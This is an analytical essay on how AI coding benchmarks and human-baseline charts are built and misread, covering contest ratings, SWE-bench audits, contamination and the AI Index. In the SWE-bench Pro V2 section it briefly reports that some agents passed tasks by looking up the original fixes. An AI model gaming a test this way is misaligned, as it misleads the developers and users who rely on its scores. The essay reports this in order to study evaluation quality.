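Neither HumanEval nor MBPP seems ever to have had a measured human baseline. Austin and colleagues say they designed MBPP's problems for entry-level programmers to solve, but that is an aim rather than a measured result. Chen and colleagues expect a strong student who has finished an introductory course to solve more of HumanEval than Codex does, but this is a guess about people who never took the test. HumanEval still appears in Our World in Data's chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which sets human performance at zero. Neither the chart's notes nor its data source, Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, gives the human score that zero represents.

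Without a human baseline, nobody can say whether or when models passed people on these problems. BigCodeBench, a harder programming benchmark, has a partial one. In a forum thread (Ouz-G, in *Human baseline*), its maintainers told a user that experienced programmers had passed 97% of a sampled subset. If programmers would do as well on HumanEval, GPT-4's score of 88.4% means it failed nearly four times as many problems as they would. But if they had to write each function in two minutes without running it, they might score 80%, and GPT-4 would have been ahead in 2023.

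### Ratings from contests

Programming contests offer a way round this, because people and models can attempt the same new problems. Codeforces, one of the largest contest sites, ranks everyone who enters a contest by the problems they solve, with penalties for slowness and for wrong submissions. It also gives each person a rating, using a version of the system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the formula for the chance that player A finishes ahead of player B:

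P = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where r_A and r_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of finishing ahead. A lead of 400 points means 91%, or odds of 10 to 1, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,600 or 2,800 and 3,200. The logit of P is the rating gap divided by about 174, so this is Rasch's model with an opponent in place of a test item. If the formula fits, Elo ratings form an interval scale for the odds of winning.

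Contest ratings predict who will rank higher, but they don't measure how much better one programmer is than another. Suppose two people always solve the same problems, but one always finishes five minutes earlier. The faster one ranks higher every time, and the formula can match that record only if the gap between their ratings grows without limit, even though their programs are equally good. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions. A programmer rated 3,000 therefore isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. A rating of 2,000 in chess also can't be compared with a rating of 2,000 on Codeforces, because the two groups of players have never competed at the same thing.

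Most of the Codeforces ratings that developers report for AI models are estimates. *Solvita* (2026), a paper about a programming agent, says explicitly that its figures are not official account ratings. The usual method takes a past contest, works out the rank m the model would have had among the n people who entered, and finds the rating r that would lead us to expect that rank:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)),

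where r_i is the rating of person i and the sum runs over all n people. If 1,000 people rated 1,500 enter and the model's rank is 91st, its rating is about 1,900. First place would give about 2,700, and no model, however strong, could get more from that contest.

These estimates vary widely. Zheng and colleagues note that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had a rating of 2,029 in its first report and 1,530 in a later one. By the formula, a player with the higher rating would beat a player with the lower one 95% of the time.

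Part of the problem is that a model can write several programs at once, and testers have to decide in which order it would have submitted them. Putting all the failures first instead of last changed a rating by up to 394 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia models, averages over all orders. If k of N programs are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is (N − k)/(k + 1), so a model with two correct programs out of eight is penalized for two failures.

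The choice of contest matters more. Codeforces sorts its contests into four divisions, with the hardest problems in Division 1. Zheng and colleagues rated DeepSeek v3.1 at 2,070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. Some of that gap is probably noise, because they used only two contests per division and their own test cases. But *Nemotron-Cascade* also found one model rated above 2,600 in one contest and below 1,000 in another. Averaging over dozens of contests smooths out these swings, but testers still choose which contests to include.

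### AI systems in live contests

Live contests avoid most of these problems, and AI systems now win them. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school pupils, and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants in 2025. Later in 2025, OpenAI solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three university students compete, and Google's Gemini solved 10.

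The human competitors were stronger at the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the seven-hour algorithm contest and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Two of the problems were too hard for any of the 12 human finalists to solve, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). OpenAI also won the other division, in which contestants spend many hours improving an approximate solution to one open-ended problem.

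At the IOI in August 2026, an Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human score was 498.27, and the gold medal cutoff was 361.12. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, ran the system before the problems became public, with the same time limits, submission limits and internet restrictions as the contestants. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. OpenAI's ICPC run in 2025 had closer oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system had the same PDF of problems and five-hour limit as the teams, and submitted its programs to an official judge.

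AI systems can use far more resources than people in the same contest time. In Nvidia's tests on the 2025 IOI problems, its system drafted up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to write better ones, for five rounds. It could therefore write up to 1,000 drafts per problem while staying within the 50-submission limit that people also had. The larger of Nvidia's two models averaged 304 points with a single program per problem and 502 with the full procedure, when gold required 438.3. Extra attempts similarly raised Codex's score on HumanEval. They can also be expensive. The Japanese company Sakana AI spent about $1,300, mostly on access to the models behind its agent, to win a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people, according to Aliyeva (2026), in *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*.

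Contest points don't measure the size of a lead any better than percentages do. A score of 400 at the IOI would have missed gold in 2025 and won it in 2026, because the cutoff depends on the contestants' results. OpenAI's 8,300 points at AtCoder don't show that its system is twice as good as the runner-up, since the contest had only five problems. Przemysław Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model in the open-ended division a year earlier, guessed that people would need at least a few more days of work to match the AI's score there, though he said this was hard to predict exactly.

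### Keeping the problems new

Big live contests are rare and have few problems, so researchers also build larger sets from recent ones. LiveCodeBench (2024) collects problems from contest sites and records their publication dates. Testers can then score a model using only problems published after its training data ends, so it can't have seen the answers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) based its ratings on Codeforces problems from January to July 2025, taken from a successor, LiveCodeBench Pro. But a model trained in late 2026 could have read solutions to all of them. Replacing old problems with new ones fixes that, but the new ones may be easier or harder, so scores from different periods aren't directly comparable.

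Ficek and colleagues removed the LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the 22,000 contest problems on which they trained their models. Their smaller model still rose from 17.6% to 71.6% on that benchmark, mostly by learning from worked solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which itself scored 69.5%. But with one attempt per problem on the 2025 IOI, the smaller model scored 48.5% to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 55.3%, and on the 2025 ICPC problems it scored 51.0% to 65.8%. All three tests consist of contest problems that models solve by writing short programs, yet the two models do not rank in the same order on all three.

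## Fixing bugs in real software: the SWE-bench family

HumanEval and contest problems require a short new program, but much professional programming consists of changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on that kind of work, using bugs that programmers have already fixed. AI developers have since reported scores on it and its derivatives in most of their announcements about coding. Those scores rose from 2% to above 90% in three years, though the tasks changed over that period.

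*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, where users of a program can report a fault or request a feature in a post called an issue. A programmer who wants to resolve the issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests gathered.

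### One task, step by step

The model gets the text of the issue and a copy of the whole project from before the fix. One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation for other software. The issue reports that sections headed "Other Parameters" are formatted wrongly when a certain setting is on. The model has to find the cause and return a patch, a list of lines to delete and add. Finding the cause is a large part of the work because the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmers changed only 33 lines on average.

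The harness then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set failed on the old code and passed after the original fix, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks that the model hasn't broken something else. Half the tasks have 51 or more tests in the second set. The model gets no credit for a task if any test in either set fails.

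In the Sphinx example, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for this work found the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on. One test produces documentation with the setting off, so the model failed.

The programmers who fixed the bugs wrote these tests to check their own solutions, often after a long discussion with colleagues. Most disputes about SWE-bench scores arise because the tests weren't designed to fairly assess someone who has read only the issue.

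### From 2% to 95%

The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It couldn't explore the project and had to write a patch from files picked by a search program. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the original fix had changed, it solved 4.8%. Later systems let the model work as an agent that opens files, runs commands and revises its patch over many turns. By August 2024, the best of them solved 20%.

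By then, OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks were impossible. One is based on a bug report for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which someone asks whether the software is meant to ignore an option called "copy". To pass, a model's patch must display a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers chose in a later discussion, which the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks for faults like this. Three developers reviewed each task, and one serious objection was enough to drop it. They dropped 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540, and OpenAI published 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified.

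GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench with the same harness. Some of that gain came from easier tasks, because the screening removed a larger share of the long ones. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

By February 2026, the best score on Verified was 80.9%. Later that year, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page where Morph, which sells coding tools, collects developers' scores.

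### What a person would score

There seems to be no published human pass rate for SWE-bench or any of its revisions, so nobody can say when, or whether, models overtook people. The closest substitute is a set of estimates by OpenAI's reviewers of how long a developer would need for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They put 196 tasks at under 15 minutes, 259 at 15 minutes to an hour, and 45 at over an hour. A model could therefore fail every task that takes more than an hour and still score 91%.

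The estimates assume a developer who can work out the solution. OpenAI expects a typical software engineer to score below 100%, but didn't measure this. The programmers who wrote the original fixes solved every task by definition, but they could ask questions, and many of them also wrote the tests.

*RefactorBench* (2025), a different benchmark that tests changes spanning several files, does have a measured human score. One skilled developer, given five minutes per task, solved 87% of the tasks, while an agent using GPT-4 solved 18% from the same instructions. Because this is one person's score on different tasks, it is weak evidence about human performance on SWE-bench. The AI Index nevertheless compares scores on Verified with a human baseline, and other researchers use the time estimates to rate models by the length of the tasks they can finish.

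### The 82 faulty tasks

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw the engineers reported.

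The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests require a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one task is to make pylint, a program that checks Python code, read a certain kind of label when it draws diagrams. The tests look for a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests cover features missing from the description. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and its tests check all three, but the task describes only one. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

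The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks. The 82 faulty ones are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%. More generally,

score = (1 − b) × s + b × g,

where b is the share of faulty tasks, s the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and g the share of faulty tasks that it passes anyway. If g is zero, a score of 80.9% means that the model solved 97% of the sound tasks, and almost no room for improvement was left in February 2026. But Claude Fable 5's 95.0% is 475 tasks out of 500, and only 418 are sound, so it must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones, or 70%.

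Luck and good judgment can explain some of this. OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a strong model might well choose the name get_annotation because it fits the project's style. If it guessed such details right one time in five, it would gain 16 tasks and reach about 87%. Reaching 95% would take seven correct guesses in ten, and wording like the scikit-learn warning's is much harder to guess than a function's name. Prior exposure to the fixes more likely explains most of the rest.

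The 83.6% ceiling is approximate. OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, but the page also mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors, which would put the ceiling at 90 to 95%. The audit may also have missed some faulty tasks, because it covered only those that o3 tended to fail. If o3 passed other faulty tasks from memory, the ceiling for a model without that memory is lower than 83.6%.

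Lenient tests instead raise scores, as they did on HumanEval. OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find them, because a task with lenient tests usually appears solved. They help only models that don't solve every sound task correctly, so the 97% above probably includes some wrong fixes.

### How researchers detect prior exposure

OpenAI had noticed signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new option called edit_only in Django, a tool for building websites, but the issue doesn't clearly ask for it. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such an option around version 4.1.

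OpenAI then ran a more systematic check. It gave GPT-5 the description, original fix and tests for each task in Verified, and had it question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could adapt its approach to the answers. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the answers contained, and for the strongest cases a further judge checked that the details hadn't come from GPT-5. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Given only the identifier of a Django task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited the faulty rule for checking usernames, the corrected rule and the line numbers of the change.

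These examples show that the models remember some fixes, but not how many. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tried to measure that. Human experts split each issue into pieces, from vague to specific, and revealed them to a model one by one before it had seen any of the project's code. Each model showed evidence of prior exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall actual lines of the fix or details of the tests. The 18% figure is safer because the 65% appears to include cases where a model named only the right file or function, which anyone who knows Django well could sometimes do from the issue alone.

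All of this can happen without a developer deliberately training on the benchmark. The 12 projects are public and popular, so their code, fixes and release notes are likely to end up in training data. OpenAI also found evidence that models that had seen a task in training were more likely to solve it, because they knew details missing from its description. Contamination therefore raises scores most on the faulty tasks.

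Researchers can also check for contamination by testing models on new issues, as LiveCodeBench does with new contest problems. Jimenez and colleagues did this in 2023 and found that most models scored about the same on tasks from before and after that year, but scores were under 5%, too low to show much difference. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) found a much larger gap. A system that scored 43.2% on Verified scored less than half that on newly collected issues, where no system did better than 19.25%. This gap is weaker evidence of memorisation than it looks, because the new tasks hadn't been through the manual screening that Verified had. Screening alone had doubled GPT-4o's score in 2024, so it could account for most of the gap.

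### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, with harder tasks and several precautions against contamination. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Pro excludes such small changes, and its average fix is 107 lines across four files. It also covers languages other than Python.

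SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks in three parts. The 731 public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues hoped this would deter companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups, and 858 are held back to check for overfitting later.

Because the tests are so particular, people wrote a list of requirements for each task. In one task, a model has to make Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book, use Google Books as a backup source of information. One requirement is that the program log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one result for a book number. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, so about two-thirds of its successes depended on knowing what the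 tests would check.

OpenAI recommended Pro as the replacement for Verified in February 2026. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix for a Pro task. Scores on Pro's public tasks rose from GPT-5's 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026.

Scores on the startups' private code are lower. According to Morph, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 61.5% of the public tasks and 51.5% of the private ones, while GPT-5.4 solved 59.1% and 43.4%. Models may have memorized some of the public fixes, or the private code may be harder to work with, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

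### The same model in different harnesses

Some of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from the harness. The 23.3% run limited the model to 50 turns and $2 of spending. Under those limits, GPT-5 scored 25.9% at a higher reasoning setting. At that same setting, it scored 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues, which had no spending cap. The larger budget added 16 points, over a quarter of the 57-point rise, without any change to the model. Developers also run their models in harnesses they have tuned for them, which can add a similar amount. According to Morph, GPT-5.2 Codex scored 41.0% in Scale's harness and 56.4% in OpenAI's.

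Weaker models depended on the harness even more. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on an easier 300-task version of SWE-bench with an early search-based harness, and 28.3% with the best harness available.

Because of these differences, the same benchmark can have several record scores. The best score on the public tasks is 61.5% on Scale Labs' own leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, while the highest developer-reported score on Morph's page is 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Even Scale's leaderboard mixes conditions, since some models ran with 50 turns and others with 250, and the five highest scores come from a different harness than most of the rest.

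Testing every model in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, as the Center for AI Safety does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. But scores still depend on the harness. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified improved so much that its main chart now leaves out all earlier results. A common harness may also suit one developer's models better than another's. Someone choosing a coding tool may learn more from scores in the developer's own harness, since that is closer to what they would use.

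Testers don't always use the same tasks either. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in Verified that don't run reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anything from 71.5% to 76% on all 500. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small in practice, because models can solve most of the tasks it drops.

### The audit and repair of Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro five months after making it, in a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind this decision. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those 286 reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the project's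 code and run tests investigated each task, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

Lenient tests don't lower scores. The engineers judged them the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. Without these, the tests or the description get in the way of a correct solution in 23 to 25% of tasks, so a model that solves only the other tasks would score at most about 75 to 77%. An independent audit mentioned in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. If a quarter of the tasks are blocked, Claude Opus 5.5's score of 89.9% would mean that it passed about 60% of the blocked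 ones.

OpenAI had a reason to play down this test. It published the audit in the same week as its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on Pro, about 16 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the makers of Pro then found even more to fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

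They repaired or discarded 480 tasks, 66% of the benchmark. About half of these had faults only in the grading software or the test environment, some of them minor, so the total doesn't mean that two-thirds of the old scores were wrong. In 156 tasks, 21% of the benchmark, the tests went beyond the instructions or contradicted them. That is close to the share of blocked tasks that the other audits imply.

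The repairs also show that such faults had caused models to fail. One task asks for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The tests required an application to appear as "Sample", but the instructions didn't say to remove the ending from "Sample.app", and no system solved the task. After the engineers added the missing instruction, all five systems they tried solved it. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system tested on the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18.

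Dan and colleagues never changed a test to fit an instruction. When they rewrote an instruction to fix a flagged fault, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone, and they accepted the repair only if that solution passed the tests. This check shows that people can solve the repaired tasks, but it doesn't provide a human baseline, because the set excludes tasks that the engineers couldn't solve this way.

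Scores on the repaired version are far higher. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63.2% on the old public tasks, according to its developer, and 93.2% on the new ones. Dropping the 89 discarded tasks could raise the old score to 72% at most, so at least 21 points of the gain must come from the repairs and from differences in the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the new tasks, failing four of 642.

Dan and colleagues argue that a test this close to saturation is still useful. Its results show that small differences between the best models on the old version weren't differences in ability. Scores still vary among cheaper and smaller models, from 87.2% upwards. Developers can also use the test to check that an update hasn't broken their agent, since a failure on a task that every recent model solves points to a fault in the agent. When nearly every system solves nearly every task, testers can compare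 efficiency. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

In that comparison, Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses each. Two of the models scored within two points of their best in every harness, while the third, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Harnesses appear to matter much less here than on the older tests, partly because these scores are close to the 100% ceiling. In logits, which stretch the scale near 100%, Inkling's 7.5-point gap is 0.72, larger than the 0.62 between GPT-5.2 Codex's two scores on the old version.

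The repairs can't undo contamination. Some agents had been passing tasks by looking up the original fix, so the new version cuts off their network access and grades each patch in a clean copy of the project. But all the fixes were public before the developers trained these models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't stop a model from remembering a fix. The repairs also covered only the public tasks, so scores on private code still come from unrepaired tasks.

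### After Pro

No single test had taken Pro's place by late 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which runs independent tests, had dropped Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit. Anthropic still reported a Pro score of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write tests specifically for AI models. That would keep the answers out of training data for a while and avoid tests that depend on a forgotten discussion, but the tasks would no longer be real user requests, which was SWE-bench's original attraction.

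Several newer benchmarks, including FrontierCode, are much harder. FrontierCode has three sets, Extended, Main and Diamond. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* gives scores for Claude Opus 4.8, and Morph lists the same model's scores on the older tests.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% |
| FrontierCode Extended | 51.8% |
| FrontierCode Main | 34.3% |
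| FrontierCode Diamond | 13.4% |

All five rows show the same model's scores on programming tasks. A reader could conclude from the first row alone that AI has nearly mastered programming, or from the last that it can barely program. The ranking of models is more consistent than their scores. The model in the table ranked first on both FrontierCode Diamond and the old Pro tasks, followed by GPT-5.5 and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%, while on the old Pro tasks the three models scored 69.2%, 58.6% and 54.2%.

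Other tests cover less common programming languages and longer tasks. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) has 202 tasks in 13 languages, many of them less common in training data. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 81.5% of them, about eight points below the score its developer reported on Pro. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has only 20 tasks, but they are so long that an attempt uses 27 million tokens on average. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of them in June 2026, though with so few tasks, solving one more raises an agent's score by five points.

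## Charts that measure every benchmark against human performance

The same model can score 69% on SWE-bench Pro and 34% on FrontierCode Main, so raw percentages from different tests shouldn't be plotted on one axis. A popular remedy is to plot models' scores relative to human performance on each test. Two charts made this way are among the most copied pictures of AI progress. How informative they are depends on the human scores they use, some of which are hard to trace.

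### From −100 to zero

Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew the first chart in 2021. They wanted to show how quickly benchmarks stop being useful, to argue for Dynabench, their platform for tests that keep changing. Contextual AI published an updated version in 2023, and Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts on global problems, then republished the data. Contextual AI notes that by 2023, scientists and publications were using the chart as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating.

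On the republished chart, a model's position is

position = 100 × (score − human) / (human − first score).

These charts set human performance on each benchmark to 0 and the first score to −100. The first score is the best result reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A model scores +100 if it beats human performance by as much as the first score fell short of it.

GPQA shows how much these charts depend on which human score is used. GPT-4's 39% in 2023 can serve as the first score, and the best score by August 2026 was 94.6%. At least three human scores are available.

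| Human score | Who earned it | Position of a model at 94.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | experts, on the full collection | +114 |
| 69.7% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI, on the Diamond set | +81 |
| 81.2% | the experts who checked the questions, on the Diamond set | +32 |

If the human baseline is 65%, the model's lead over people is larger than people's original lead over GPT-4. With a baseline of 81.2%, the model's lead is about a third as large as people's was. The 65% isn't really the right baseline, because experts scored it on the full collection and the model scored its 94.6% on the Diamond subset. But a chart-maker could easily use it, because it appears in the paper's main results.

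The people from other fields who tried GPQA with web access scored 34%, less than GPT-4. If 34% were used as the human score, the formula above would divide by a negative number, and better models would get lower positions. Contextual AI avoids this by dividing by the absolute value of the gap between GPT-4's score and the human score. GPT-4 would then start at +100, and a model scoring 94.6% would be at +1,212.

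The first model's score matters just as much. If GPQA had come out in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored about 78%, the first model would have trailed the experts' 81.2% by only 3.2 points, and 94.6% would be plotted at +419 instead of +32. If the first model had guessed at random and scored 25%, the same 94.6% would be plotted at +24.

Small errors in the human score also distort the chart more when the first model scored close to it. If people score 80% on a test, the first model scored 70%, and a later one scores 90%, the later model is at +100. If the human score is off by five points, the later model's true position could be +33 or +300.

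The formula does handle guessing well. Correcting for it subtracts the score expected from guessing from every score on a test and divides by the same number each time. Both steps cancel out in the formula, so positions on the chart don't change.

### What the slopes depend on

Readers tend to look at the slopes, since the newer lines climb much more steeply than the older ones. Part of the difference comes from the formula. Suppose people score 90% on a test and models improve by a steady 10 points a year. If the test is published when the best model scores 30%, the line takes six years to climb from −100 to 0. If it is published when the best model scores 70%, the line takes two years and looks three times as steep, even though the questions, the human score and the rate of progress are the same.

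Benchmark makers can also shift the slope the other way by choosing questions that current models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This lowers the first score and widens its distance from the human baseline at zero.

Contextual AI points out that after GPT-3, researchers also began testing models with few or no worked examples, which made the curves slightly less steep. An older line usually shows systems trained for the task being tested, so its slope partly measures how much effort researchers put into that task. These differences don't rule out a real speed-up. GLUE, a set of language tests, saturated within a year, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, saturated even faster. But the slope of a line is a poor measure of how much faster models are improving.

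Our World in Data also replaced the benchmarks' names with the names of abilities. HumanEval became "Code generation", MMLU became "General knowledge tests", and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks picked because models did badly on them, became "Complex reasoning". When the "Code generation" line reaches zero, it means at most that models pass the tests for 164 short problems as often as an unspecified group of people would, but readers will naturally conclude that AI now writes code as well as people do.

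### The AI Index's percentages

The second chart comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index. It takes the best model of each year and divides its score by the human one:

position = 100 × score / human.

In the Index, a value of 105% means that a model "performs 5% better than the human baseline". This formula doesn't use a benchmark's first score, so the benchmark's release date can't distort it. It has other problems, which appear when we apply it to figures from the Index's own chapters. In the table, MMMU is a set of college-level questions that combine text with images, OSWorld tests agents on everyday computer tasks, and LongBench v2, which isn't on the chart, tests understanding of very long texts.

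| Benchmark | Human score | Best AI score | Position | Highest possible position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2% | 93.0% | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU, 2025 human score | 82.6% | 88.2% | 107% | 121% |
| MMMU, 2026 human score | 88.6% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 113% |
| LongBench v2 | 53.7% | 57.7% | 107% | 186% |
| OSWorld | about 72% | 66.3% | about 92% | about 139% |

No model can score above 100% on a benchmark, so each line on the chart has its own maximum, which is lower when people do well. A flawless model would look barely ahead of people on MMMU and almost twice as good on LongBench v2. The same position on the chart can also represent different leads over people. The best model reaches 107% of the human score on both benchmarks, using the 2025 human score for MMMU, but it gets about a third fewer questions wrong than people do on MMMU and 9% fewer on LongBench v2.

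The two MMMU rows differ only in the human score. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the human benchmark as 82.6%, while the 2026 edition gives 88.6% and labels it the best human expert. The top model's score as of February 2026 is therefore several points above the human benchmark in the 2025 edition but just below the one in the 2026 edition.

Unlike Kiela's formula, this one doesn't correct for guessing. MUFG's *AI Performance vs. Humans* (2025), a bank's reprint of the 2025 chart, gives 48% as the first value for GPQA. That is GPT-4's score of 39% divided by 81.2%, which confirms the human score the Index used. Blind guessing would earn 31% on this scale. If we correct both scores for guessing, GPT-4's position falls from 48% to 25%. On a test such as SWE-bench, where guessing earns nothing, 48% would need no correction.

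### "Close to 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

The 2026 edition reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified "rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". These are percentages of a human baseline, because the sentence describes the chart. The same chapter gives a best raw score of 76.8% in February 2026 for models tested in a common harness. The best score in a developer's own harness was 80.9%.

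The web summary, Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), drops that distinction, saying that performance "rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year" without mentioning the human baseline. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) repeats the claim in similar words. A reader would conclude that AI could fix nearly every bug in the benchmark, but the best systems were still failing on about one in five.

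The Index doesn't say which human score it divided by. The chart's footnote explains only the scaling, and Stanford HAI's appendix to the chapter gives sources for the model scores but lists no human baselines. But if "close to 100%" means at least 95%, and the raw score was between 76.8% and 80.9%, the human score must be between about 77% and 85%.

No known human baseline would give that number. Dividing the model's score by 100%, the score of the programmers who wrote the original fixes, gives about 81%. Dividing it by 91%, the share of tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought would take under an hour, gives at most 89%.

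The 2024 figure of 60% also seems to conflict with the previous edition. Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025) reported that scores on SWE-bench had risen by 67.3 percentage points in a year, so the best score must have been at least 67.3%. If that were 60% of human performance, people would have to score at least 112%. The two editions probably counted different models. The 2025 edition lists OpenAI's o3 as better than all earlier models at software engineering, although only safety testers had access to it in December 2024. If the 2026 edition left o3 out of 2024, the best raw score that year would have been around 50%, which is about 60% of a human score in the low 80s.

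The figures of 60% and nearly 100% would be consistent with a raw score that rose from about 50% to about 80%, if each was divided by an unexplained human score of 80-odd per cent. This is only a reconstruction, and readers shouldn't have to work it out themselves. Raw scores did reach 95% later in 2026, though contamination probably explains part of that.

### Whose performance, and under what conditions

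Most human baselines are better documented than this one, but "human performance" can still mean the average adult, the average expert, the best expert, or a committee in which each question goes to a specialist. The best expert's score is especially hard to interpret because it tends to rise with the number of experts tested. If experts average 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of three will score about 84% on average and the best of thirty about 90%, so a researcher could raise the human line six points just by recruiting more people.

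The models get this advantage automatically because the Index plots the best model of each year and often compares it with the average score of a few people.

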